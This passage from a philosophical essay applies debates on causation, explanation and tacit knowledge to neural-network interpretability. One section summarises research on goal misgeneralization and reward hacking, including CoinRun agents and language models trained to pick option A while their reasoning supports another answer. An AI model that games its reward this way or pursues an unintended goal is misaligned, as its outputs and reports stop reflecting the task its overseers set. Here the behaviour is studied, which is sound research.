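| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 4.375 |
| In the limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The first input ends up contributing 1x and the second 4x, although no training example separated them. A model with weights 5 and 0 has the same observed list but a different complete list, because it returns 5 for the inputs 1 and 0, whereas this model returns 1.

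The second input gets the larger share because of its scale, since both inputs carry the same information. If the second input is x/2 instead of 2x, the weights end at 4 and 2, so the first input contributes 4x and the second only x.

When both inputs equal x, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0 and 0 both end at 2.5, while weights that start at 1 and 0 end at 3 and 2.

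Larger models show related effects. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analysed linear networks, in which the speed of learning along a direction depends on how much the training data vary in it. Features shared by a large group of examples are learned faster, and can keep a larger influence after training if the examples within groups differ enough. In the two-input example, the data don't vary at all in the direction that would separate the inputs, so training never changes the weights in that direction. Lim and colleagues also tested non-linear image networks. In one dataset of handwritten digits, 95% of the images in one class had a small patch in the corner, against 5% in the other. The features learned fastest focused on the patch, not the shape of the digit.

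*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result about a small non-linear network trained to tell whether two digits differ. The data also contain a simpler cue that correlates with the right answer. The cue competes with the correct rule during training and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the cue always comes to dominate.

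This favours Sober on the question of minds and laws. Gradient descent has no intentions, and knowing how the procedure works is enough to predict the weights 1 and 2 without a general law of selection. The size of an input affects how much its weight changes, much as the shape of a marble affects whether it fits through a hole in the filter. The match with Sober isn't perfect, because both inputs helped to reduce the error. By his definition there was selection for using each of them, though to different degrees.

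The weights 5 and 0 give zero error, as do 1 and 2, so a procedure that tried millions of random weights and kept whichever scored best would have no basis for choosing between them. Which pair training favors depends on how gradient descent reaches a good score, the scale of the inputs, and the starting weights. *What Darwin Got Wrong*, which Fodor co-wrote, complains that Darwinists explain traits by the environment and neglect what is inside the organism. A similar complaint about explanations of networks would be fair.

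The case of identical inputs supports Fodor even more strongly. A model with weights 3 and 2 relies more on its first input, as changing one input at a time shows. But training did not select for using the first input more than the second, since it treated the two alike and the whole difference was there before training began. A selected-effect account would have to allow that a component can do one thing more than another without having been selected to do so.

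### Agents trained on goals that coincide

Goals can be coextensive too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same courses of action are best for both in every training situation. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the unintended goal in new situations while remaining as competent as before. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

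The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

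An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that the agent learned to go for the coin if the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training.

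The coin and the end of the level are related much as food and dark dots are in the frog's case. Touching the coin produced the reward, and the layout of the level seems to have guided the movement that led to it. Both belong in a causal explanation of why training kept the agent's behaviour. Experiments can determine what guides the behaviour, but not what it was for.

But an experiment that separates two properties can leave others that still always occur together. An agent that ignores the coin might be moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. So the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the critic had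 learned to value being at the wall. The two parts had been trained together on levels where going right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always coincided.

In a maze experiment from the same study, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Computers represent pure yellow as equal amounts of red and green, so on a black background the line appeared identically in the image's red and green channels, like the two identical inputs in the calculation above. When the agents later had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

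These agents differed only in their random seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained on, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. "The agent learned the colour" was too simple a description, since many agents had learned to rely on one particular colour channel, though preferences between red and green lines accounted for only a little over half of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. In another batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

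In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents trained on levels where two goals usually coincide. They proved that if the levels that separate the goals are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in every level and still count as nearly optimal. In two of their three maze environments, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. So an agent can learn an unintended goal even when the list of training cases includes examples that rule it out.

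Their remedy was to train more often on levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible score. In a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, an agent that ignores the cheese does badly when it is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those levels. Every version of the method worked in this maze when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The method did less well when such levels were extremely rare, because it often had none to select.

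*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, August 2026) is the most direct successor for language models. Mishra and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reward. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A, so "choose the correct answer" and "choose A" earned the same reward. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, where guessing would get 25%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

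Larger Qwen2.5 models remained accurate after the same training and didn't choose A especially often. They could already do mathematics, so a difference that existed before training might explain this result, as the starting weights do in the calculation with identical inputs. But Mishra and colleagues found that size alone didn't predict which models would switch to choosing A, and they didn't establish what does.

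Some models learned to choose A without losing the ability to find the right answer. In 66% of cases, another language model judged that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's written reasoning supported the correct solution but its final choice was wrong, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The model could therefore be accurately described as solving the problem in its reasoning and as choosing A in its final answer.

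Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled, so that choosing A no longer guaranteed a reward. This training separated the two rules only on mathematics problems, and many of the models recovered there. But on 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, two of the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A about 84% of the time.

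## Whether "causes" and "explains" depend on how a state is described

Sober held that "selection for" depends on how a trait is described because it contains a claim about causes. But causation seems to happen regardless of how anyone describes it. In 1967, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that causal claims pass the substitution test, and that the claims that fail it are explanations.

Davidson compared "The short circuit caused the fire" with a longer version, in which the fact that a short circuit occurred made it the case that a fire occurred. The short version relates two events, while the longer one joins two whole sentences. Davidson thought that ordinary causal claims relate events, so they stay true when the same events are described differently. For example, if Smith died because he fell off a ladder, and Smith was the first man on the moon, then the fall caused the death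 of the first man on the moon, even though his trip to the moon played no part in his death.

Davidson also used this view to answer John Stuart Mill, who thought that people usually name only part of a cause. For example, striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around. Davidson's reply was that the striking of this match was the striking of a dry match in air, so "the striking" refers to the whole event even though it doesn't mention those conditions. Similarly, a researcher who says that the activation at layer 12 caused a model's answer has picked out the whole vector without listing its numbers.

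Some sentences with "caused" don't fit this pattern. Someone might say that a collapse was caused not by a bolt's giving way but by its giving way so suddenly. Only one event happened to the bolt, so if the sentence were about events, the speaker would be both affirming and denying that this event caused the collapse. Davidson classed such sentences as rudimentary explanations. He held that explanations typically relate statements rather than events, and that "causally explains" would express the meaning of these sentences better than "caused".

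### From a fire to Nero's fiddle

Davidson had a formal argument against treating "caused" or "because" as a word that joins sentences. Anscombe (1969), in *Causality and Extensionality*, accepted the argument but drew a different conclusion from it. The argument assumes that "because" passes the substitution test for names, and that any sentence after "because" can give way to a logically equivalent one. With a version of the trick that Anscombe mentions in a footnote, it goes like this:

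1. The alarm rang because there was a fire.
2. Count the numbers that are even primes and such that there was a fire. The only even prime is 2, so this "fire count" is 1 if there was a fire and 0 if there wasn't. "There was a fire" is therefore logically equivalent to "the fire count is 1", and the alarm rang because the fire count is 1.
3. Suppose that Nero fiddled. Then the "Nero count", defined in the same way, is also 1. "The fire count" and "the Nero count" name the same number, so the alarm rang because the Nero count is 1.
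4. "The Nero count is 1" is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled". So the alarm rang because Nero fiddled.

The argument works equally well with any other true sentence in place of the one about Nero's fiddling, so at least one of its assumptions must be rejected. Davidson rejected the assumption that "caused" joins sentences, while Anscombe rejected free substitution. Mellor (2004) disputes the argument itself, holding in *Facts As Causes* that most causes and effects are facts and that this objection to the view can be answered.

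Anscombe's examples make free substitution look doubtful. In one, a child died because his mother is Rhesus-negative, a blood type that can lead a mother's immune system to attack her baby's blood. If she is also the tallest girl in town, substitution gives "the child died because the tallest girl in town is Rhesus-negative", and most people would want to add "but not because she is the tallest". Similarly, a speech by Charles de Gaulle might cause an international crisis because he is President of France, but it would be strange to say there was a crisis because the man with the biggest nose in France made a speech.

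Anscombe thought the sentence about the nose had two readings. On the first, it means that there was a crisis because a particular man, who in fact has the biggest nose, made a speech. This is true, and it would stay true under any other description of de Gaulle. On the second, the nose is part of the explanation, and the sentence is false. Someone who believes that descriptions of the same person can be freely substituted can reply that every version is true and that some merely explain more. Anscombe knew this reply and objected that nobody had given a good reason to want it.

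Strawson (1992) separated the two kinds of claim more sharply. Causality, if it is a natural relation, holds between events and conditions that have places and times, regardless of how they are described, whereas explanation holds between facts, which have no place or time. For example, a man's death may come at a bad moment and wreck some negotiations. His death happened at a certain time, but the *fact* that he died then didn't happen at any time. English often blurs the difference because "due to" and "responsible for" can express either relation.

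Strawson therefore disliked the common formula that an event explains something "under a description". He thought we should ask which fact about one event explains which fact about the other, because people state facts and describe events. He also thought that explanation involves human minds. Roughly, one fact explains another if learning the first would tend to make people understand, given what they already know, why the second holds. But he insisted that a fact's power to explain must have some basis in nature. If so, a complete record of a network could contain that basis without showing which facts would help someone understand the network.

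### The soprano and the activation vector

Fred Dretske gave the best-known example of a cause with an irrelevant feature. A soprano sings meaningful words at a high pitch and shatters a glass. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* points out that the effect would be the same if the sounds had no meaning. The singing is a single event that caused the shattering. If causal claims are only about events, we can't use them to say that the pitch and volume mattered but the meaning didn't.

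Davidson accepted this in reply to his critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, he denied that an event causes anything in virtue of being one sort of event or another. He thought that asking which sort was responsible made no more sense than asking whether an effect came from the event's being described in English or in German. This answer would be a problem for interpretability researchers, who already know that a network's internal states cause its outputs and want to find out which features of those states are responsible.

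Sober's way of dividing the sentence is more useful here. In "*a*'s having F caused *b*'s having G", we can replace the names of *a* and *b* freely, Sober says, but not the words for the properties F and G. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed a test for claims of this form in 1987. *a*'s being F brings about *b*'s being G if:

- *a* causes *b*;
- *a* is F and *b* is G;
- if *a* had not been F, *b* would not have been G;
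- *a*'s being F and *b*'s being G are logically and metaphysically independent.

An imaginary language model continues "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". At the word "Curie", layer 12 produces an activation vector that later layers use. This vector can be truly described as "the value at layer 12", "the vector with norm 7.3" (the norm is its length) or "the state that encodes the subject's name". All three descriptions refer to the same cause of the answer, but they differ in whether the property they mention helps to explain the answer.

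The vector's norm probably doesn't matter. Many transformers rescale a vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a vector with the same direction and a norm of 7.4 would most likely still lead to "Warsaw". Whether the layer matters depends on the rest of the network. If a researcher could move the vector to layer 13 and get the same answer, its position at layer 12 explains little. But if the only attention head that looks up birthplaces reads from layer 12, the position matters.

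To test the third description, a researcher could patch in the vector from a prompt about Albert Einstein. If the answer changes to "Ulm", that is some evidence that the encoded name matters. It isn't conclusive, because the new vector also differs in other ways and may encode a nationality or profession as well. A better experiment would change only the part that encodes the name.

On the first of Anscombe's readings, the description only identifies which vector we are talking about, so "the value at layer 12 explains the output" and "the vector with norm 7.3 explains the output" can both be true. On the second reading, the property named in the description must itself explain the output. Only "the state that encodes the subject's name" seems likely to meet that requirement, and it is unclear whether "the value at layer 12" does.

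The fourth condition excludes descriptions that satisfy the third automatically but explain nothing, such as "the state that makes the model answer 'Warsaw'". "Encodes the subject's name" comes close to being such a description if researchers say that a state encodes the name only when later layers treat it as the name. They might instead mean that a separate classifier can recover the name from the vector. That definition is independent of the answer, but the later layers may not use what the classifier finds, in which case the encoded name would be like the soprano's words.

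A further objection is that the later layers respond only to numbers. If every number in the vector stayed the same but, because of some difference in the earlier layers, the vector no longer encoded a name, the model would still answer "Warsaw". By this stricter test, only the numbers matter. LePore and Loewer discussed the same objection about minds and brains, and replied that one can also keep the encoding fixed and change the numbers. Other prompts about Curie produce slightly different numbers, and the model still answers "Warsaw" as long as the vector encodes her name. If the test rules out the encoding, it seems to rule out the exact numbers too.

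Louise Antony answered that the two cases aren't symmetrical on Davidson's theory, because he held that mental descriptions figure in no strict laws. The network has a similar asymmetry. Its weights and the exact numbers in all its states at a given layer determine the output, but the fact that a vector encodes the name does not, since the vector could encode "Curie" in a direction that the later layers don't use. So researchers need to add to their usual explanation that the vector encodes the name *in a form that the later layers use*. With that addition, LePore and Loewer's reply seems fair.

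### When two explanations could never come apart

The vector's norm and the name it encodes can vary separately. "Because" may also distinguish facts that can't vary separately, which would make it hyperintensional. In an example from the philosopher Benjamin Schnieder, it is raining, so it is not the case that it isn't raining. The second fact seems to hold because of the first, not the other way round, although neither could hold without the other. Daniel Nolan also counts explanation as hyperintensional, and thinks some distinctions of this kind belong to the world and not just to how we represent it.

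The sensitivity of "because" to description isn't simply a matter of ignorance, since "because" and "knows" each allow a substitution that the other doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Lois Lane, who can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is. But if Clark is in New York because he loves the Guggenheim Museum, then Superman is there for that reason too. "Knows" allows a swap between a claim and the statement that the claim is true. Lois knows that Clark loves the museum if and only if she knows that the sentence "Clark loves the museum" is true. The same swap fails with "because", since the sentence is true because Clark loves the museum, but it would be absurd to say that he loves the museum because he loves the museum.

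Timothy Williamson, whose vixen example casts doubt on such judgements, thinks people accept "A because B" when B seems a good answer to "Why A?". A good answer usually explains the unfamiliar by the familiar, and what is familiar varies with the conversation and the listener. On this view, philosophers who introduce finer distinctions between facts are *overfitting*, like a statistician whose model has so many adjustable parts that it reproduces the errors in the data.

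Philosophers who accept the finer distinctions also face problems. Schnieder (2010), in *A Puzzle about 'Because'*, shows that three plausible assumptions about the word "because" cause trouble when combined with a common view of conceptual analysis. The vixen example suggests how this might happen. If being a vixen just is being a female fox, then "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" seems to explain a fact by citing that same fact. Schnieder later developed a formal logic for "because" in *A Logic for 'Because'* (Schnieder, 2011), so the finer distinctions need not rest on feeling alone. But we can use a logic to work out what follows from a set of judgements without showing that the judgements are right.

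Much of this dispute can be avoided for networks. "The output is 1 because the digits add up to an odd number" and "the output is 1 because exactly one of the digits is 1" describe the same pairs of digits in every possible case, so Williamson could deny that they differ in truth. But "the output is 1 because the network added the digits" and "the output is 1 because the network answered two questions and subtracted" describe different internal events, and either could happen without the other. Someone who rejects hyperintensional distinctions can still accept that the sum rule explains one network and the two-question rule another.

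### Treating properties as objects

Someone who wants only extensional claims can make a stronger reply, which applies to hearts and marbles as well as to digits. In Sober's sieve, all and only the round marbles are red. "The marble went through because it was round" is true, and it becomes false if "red" replaces "round". The reply goes as follows:

1. The substitution test replaces a name with another name *for the same thing*.
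2. We can rewrite the sentence so that it names a property and a fact: "The property of being round explains the marble's going through."
3. The property of being round and the property of being red are two different things, even if the same marbles have both.
4. Putting one in place of the other is therefore like replacing "Superman" with "Batman". The sentence may well become false, but this doesn't count against extensionality.
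5. A fair test would use another name for the same property, such as "the property that Sober said the sieve selects for". That replacement leaves the sentence true.

"Explains" then relates properties or facts, just as "is taller than" relates people. Philosophers have treated *grounding*, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "grounds" relates two facts, we might be able to refer to those facts in any way we like. But "the fact that Socrates and Plato exist" contains a sentence, and replacing that sentence with an equivalent one may produce a name for a different fact.

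The reply is correct but incomplete, because step 3 depends on being able to tell two properties from one property with two names. Sets with the same members are identical, but different properties can have the same instances. *Fine-Grained Type-Free Intensionality* (Bealer 1989) gives the examples of being a round square and being the thirteenth Apostle, which are different properties even though nothing has either of them. Bealer calls things of this kind *intensional entities*.

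The rewritten sentence passes the substitution test because the difference between being round and being red is now in the objects it names. In *'Tensions*, David Lewis (1983) observed something similar about theories of meaning. If a theory states all its rules in terms of intensions and never mentions extensions, it looks as if it has become purely extensional. Quine wouldn't have accepted the rewritten sentence, because it names properties. He distrusted properties because he refused to admit any kind of object without a clear account of when two of them are the same.

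The round marbles are the same marbles as the red ones, so a list of instances can't distinguish the two properties and can't supply the account that step 3 needs. A list of every *possible* marble would distinguish them, since some possible round marbles are green. But listing possible instances would not distinguish having three sides from having three angles, because any closed shape with straight edges that has one property also has the other. We could distinguish these by how their definitions are built up, but we would then have to specify which differences in wording matter. We might also count properties as the same when they have the same effects, but that would be circular if we also used properties to define "having an effect".

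Researchers who study networks can distinguish two directions in a network's activation space by their coordinates, even when the network's activity lies along both on exactly the same inputs. In this precise sense, a copying signal and an unused addition that always accompanies it are two things. But applying this standard requires looking inside the network, so a list of inputs and outputs is not enough. The standard is also too strict for most explanations, because two networks could encode a subject's name in different directions.

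### Woodward's variables

James Woodward's *interventionist* account comes closest to applying this reply. It replaces properties with *variables*, such as temperature or shape, each with a range of possible values. X causes Y if, with suitable background conditions held fixed, some intervention that changes X would also change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. We explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if the variables that cause it had taken other values.

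For Sober's marbles, the variables are shape and colour. Repainting a round marble doesn't stop it going through the sieve, but giving it corners may. So shape explains the result and colour doesn't, whether we call shape "shape" or "the variable that Sober cared about". The account also provides part of the missing standard, because two variables are clearly different if someone can change one without changing the other. An intervention list already contains the results of such changes.

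Some variables, however, such as the norm of a vector, can be changed to the same new value in more than one way. Suppose a vector consists of the numbers 3 and 4, so its norm is 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), and the next layer uses only the first number. A researcher doubles the norm to see what happens.

| Vector after the change | Norm | What the next layer uses |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 | 10 | 6 |
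| 3, 9.54 | 10 | 3 |
| 0, 10 | 10 | 0 |

Depending on how a researcher doubles the norm, the number that the next layer uses doubles, stays the same or falls to zero. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses the same problem with total cholesterol. A drug can raise total cholesterol by raising either of two kinds, which have different effects on the heart. Many writers on causal inference conclude from such cases that some variables are not suitable as causes.

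Ruling out these variables still leaves more than one choice. *Green and grue causal variables* (2016) starts from Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. ("Grue" is a colour word invented by Nelson Goodman that fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does.) In a transformer, for example, the state after a layer is the state before it plus whatever the layer adds. Suppose that, for one number in the state, the addition doesn't depend on the earlier value. A researcher who records the number before and after the layer finds that the first value causes the second, while one who records the number before the layer and the addition finds no causal connection between them, even though each can calculate the other's numbers exactly.

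The two researchers don't contradict each other, because the value after the layer is a different variable from the addition. Woodward has said that X is a cause of Y if X passes his test in at least one set of variables, so the second researcher's choice of variables can't make the first researcher's claim false. The choice matters more for what counts as a direct cause and what makes a good explanation. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) grants that many methods reach different conclusions with different variables. He assumes that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for making them.

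Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's account doesn't constrain the variables enough to show why abstract explanations are sometimes best. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red and has just pecked at a scarlet square. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson square too. But if the colour variable has only two values, scarlet and blue, changing scarlet to blue stops the pecking, so "scarlet" passes Woodward's test.

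One repair is to require that a variable's values cover every colour the pigeon might see. This favours "red" over "scarlet", because many changes from scarlet to another red make no difference to the pigeon's behaviour. But somebody has to decide which colours to include. If every red object in the pigeon's laboratory is scarlet, the two explanations work equally well there. A researcher who tests a model only on famous scientists has the same problem choosing between "encodes the subject's name" and "encodes which scientist this is".

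A defender of lists can at first avoid choosing variables by recording what happens in a network for every possible setting of every internal number. That record would include all three rows of the norm table and both descriptions of the transformer layer. But nothing in the record groups together the settings that encode "Curie", or marks that grouping as the one to use in an explanation. Researchers have to add the grouping themselves, and in causal abstraction they do so explicitly with an alignment map.

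## Two sets of rules that produce the same sentences

By 1970, linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky were claiming that English speakers tacitly follow one particular grammar, even if other grammars would generate exactly the same sentences. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) asked what evidence could favour one of these grammars over another.

Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined version by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars generate the same infinite set of sentences. Each therefore *fits* what all the boys say, meaning that it truly describes their behaviour. But a grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding means helping to cause the behaviour. Quine added that a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. By that standard,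 both grammars fit native speakers and neither guides them. In a similar example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a cyclist rounding a corner moves as certain equations in physics describe, but she doesn't need to know them.

Two grammars that generate the same sentences fit the same speakers, so "fits" passes the substitution test. "Guides" fails it, because one of the grammars can guide a speaker while the other doesn't. Since no possible sentence would distinguish the grammars, "guides" creates a hyperintensional context, as "computes its output by" did for the sum rule and the two-question rule. Quine didn't mind this in the case of the schoolboys, who can say which rules they learned, but he was puzzled by Chomsky's intermediate idea that one of two such grammars guides people who can't state either.

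Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, summarise Quine's point that if a language has one finite grammar, it has infinitely many that generate the same sentences with the same meanings. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine said that asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what would make an answer correct. He thought the claim that one division is right would make sense only if it were linked to something observable that speakers are disposed to do, beyond accepting the sentences of the language. For example, they might accept some transformations of a sentence and not others.

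Chomsky distrusted talk of dispositions. He remarked that the probability of his producing a given English sentence is indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one. Quine replied that this leaves out the circumstances, just as nobody defines solubility as the chance that something dissolves whether or not it is in water. A disposition in Quine's sense is therefore already a list of circumstances paired with responses, and the dispute is partly about which circumstances to include.

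Chomsky suggested in 1986 that evidence from the brain could show which grammar a speaker has, as Balcarras (2023) explains in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*. If scientists found neural mechanisms corresponding to the principles of one grammar and not to the equivalent principles of another, they could infer that the speaker has the first. Balcarras accepts that this is a question for science, but objects that Chomsky didn't explain what it takes for a mechanism to correspond to a principle.

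### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans used a small language to answer Quine's challenge. The language has ten names, such as "a" for John and "b" for Harry, and ten predicates, such as "F" for being bald and "G" for being happy. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

A theory of meaning for this language could have 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another theory has only 21. Ten give the meanings of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and one is a rule of combination, which makes a sentence true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a complete list of sentences and meanings can't show which theory describes a particular speaker.

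Evans proposed that knowing a theory tacitly means having one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. By a disposition he meant a state of the speaker that causes a pattern of understanding, not just the pattern. A speaker who tacitly knows the 100-axiom theory has a separate state for each sentence, whereas a speaker who tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory has a state for "F" that contributes to understanding ten sentences. The two speakers would therefore differ in which sentences they stop understanding after brain damage and which they come to understand after a lesson.

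| Change in the speaker | With 100 axioms | With 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Loses one axiom (for "Fa", or for "F") | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 sentences |
| Loses two axioms (for "Fa" and "Gb", or for "F" and "a") | Loses 2 sentences | Loses 19 sentences |
| Hears one sentence with a new name explained | Gains 1 sentence | Gains 10 sentences |

The loss in the second row is 19 rather than 20 because "Fa" contains both forgotten words. In the last row, the teacher might explain that "Fk" means that Karen is bald. The speaker with 21 axioms can work out that "k" refers to Karen, and so understands nine more sentences she has never heard. Evans also hoped for evidence from brain science and from tests of how people perceive sentence structure.

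He didn't think tacit knowledge of an axiom was a belief, because a belief can serve many projects. Someone who believes a pot of soup contains cyanide may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. Tacit knowledge of an axiom helps only with speaking and understanding. Johnson and Lepore illustrate a similar point made by Stephen Stich. In their example, a rich theorist tells you that you'll receive a million dollars if noun phrases obey a certain rule. You may tacitly know the rule, but you won't conclude that you are about to be rich.

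On Evans's view, as Wright explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (1986), the axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about sentences, not the contents of the speaker's mental states. So the 100-axiom speaker and the 21-axiom speaker don't differ in how they think about their language, and neither needs the idea of an axiom. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) concludes that Evans's states aren't a form of knowledge. That may be right, but the two speakers would still differ in what causes them to understand a sentence.

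A defender of lists can accept all of Evans's evidence by adding the effects of damage and learning to the list. The original list paired each sentence with a meaning, while the longer one also covers what the speaker would take each sentence to mean after each thing that might have happened to her. The two theories make different predictions about the longer list, so they are no longer coextensive. Researchers extend the list for a neural network in the same way when they ablate one of its parts. The longer list is also roughly what Quine asked for, since the new entries are dispositions that go beyond accepting the right sentences. But the new entries don't show which losses count as the loss of a single axiom. If a speaker no longer understands ten sentences after a stroke, she may have lost one state that they all depended on, or ten separate states that were close together.

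### Davies's two nutrients

Martin Davies tried to state more exactly what Evans needed. He required the causal structure inside the speaker to *mirror* the structure of the theory. Roughly, if a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, then a single state of the speaker must help cause her understanding of all ten.

Davies also invented a case in which the effects of damage suggest the wrong theory. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient, one supplied along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row fails, she forgets every sentence that contains "F", as the 21-axiom theory predicts, even though she uses a list. Davies explained that the nutrient supply doesn't depend on what information the cells hold, and would work the same way if they held recipes.

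He therefore turned to how speakers revise what they know. Suppose someone discovers that "F" means tall and not bald. If she has a single state for "F", one correction changes how she understands ten sentences, whereas with only the grid she must correct ten cells.

Davies also used revision to distinguish the 21-axiom theory from one with 20 axioms, which has no rule of combination because each predicate's axiom already says how it combines with a name. (The title of his 1987 paper asks whether a 5% difference can matter.) A speaker with the separate rule could reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing that rule, whereas a speaker without it would have to change all ten predicates. Evans's dispositions distinguish these two speakers less clearly. Wright pointed out that someone with the right dispositions for names and predicates can already interpret every sentence, so the rule of combination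 adds nothing.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why another misleading mechanism, like the nutrients, couldn't imitate the pattern of revision. Whenever the speaker corrected one cell in the row for "F", a device might correct the other nine. To do this, it would have to work out that if "Fa" means that John is tall, then "Fb" means that Harry is tall. A device that can work this out is responding to what "F" contributes to each sentence, so it is hard to deny that the speaker has a state for "F". Davies's move from damage to revision therefore seems to be progress, even though he didn't explain in general what it means for a cause to be sensitive to information.

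Wright argued more broadly that, with suitable assumptions about the hidden causes, any evidence for one set of dispositions could equally support the set that goes with a rival grammar. This is a reason for caution, but scientists who study hidden causes of any kind face the same difficulty, and some of the assumptions needed to defend a rival grammar will be much less plausible than others.

### A machine that looks up every reply

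Speakers of Evans's language could memorise all of it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block extended the idea of a memorised list to ordinary conversation. He imagined programmers who consider all of the finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. The programmers pick out the strings in which one party always makes a sensible contribution, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape for a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one, and types its next line. In a variant, the programmers choose a single reply for every point in every conversation.

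The machine would converse sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had thought of that pun. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. Michael Dummett had taken the opposite view about understanding a language. He held that a robot or a Martian that behaved in the right ways would have as much claim to implicit knowledge of the language as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanism.

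Block agreed that Martians might be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claimed only that looking up replies in a list isn't a way of being intelligent. He used a chess example to answer the objection that he was changing the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds out how Jones does it stops thinking he is a genius, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already depends partly on how someone produces a performance.

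The machine is in effect a complete list with a search procedure. It also poses a problem for one of Evans's tests. If someone types, "From now on, 'blick' means teapot," and a few lines later asks how to clean a blick, a sensible reply would be about teapots, so the programmers will have included one. The machine therefore appears to learn a noun from one sentence and use it in many others, as Evans's speaker with 21 axioms would. The complete list already includes the replies that reflect anything a system learns from its input during a conversation, so such learning can't show whether the system is looking up its replies.

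Damage shows the difference in processing. If someone erases one stored reply from Block's machine, only the conversations that would have reached it go wrong, while a person who forgot what teapots are would have difficulty in every conversation about them. A defender of lists can again add these results to the list and say that a difference in processing is just a difference in what such damage would do. Block's supporters can answer that the damage is only evidence of the difference, since we knew how the machine worked before anyone imagined erasing its tape.

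Nobody could build Block's machine, for the same reason that nobody will write out the complete list of inputs and outputs for a language model. His argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. Pairs of trained networks that compute the same mapping in different ways are more realistic examples, though neither network is likely to be as obviously mindless as his machine.

### Knowing many grammars at once

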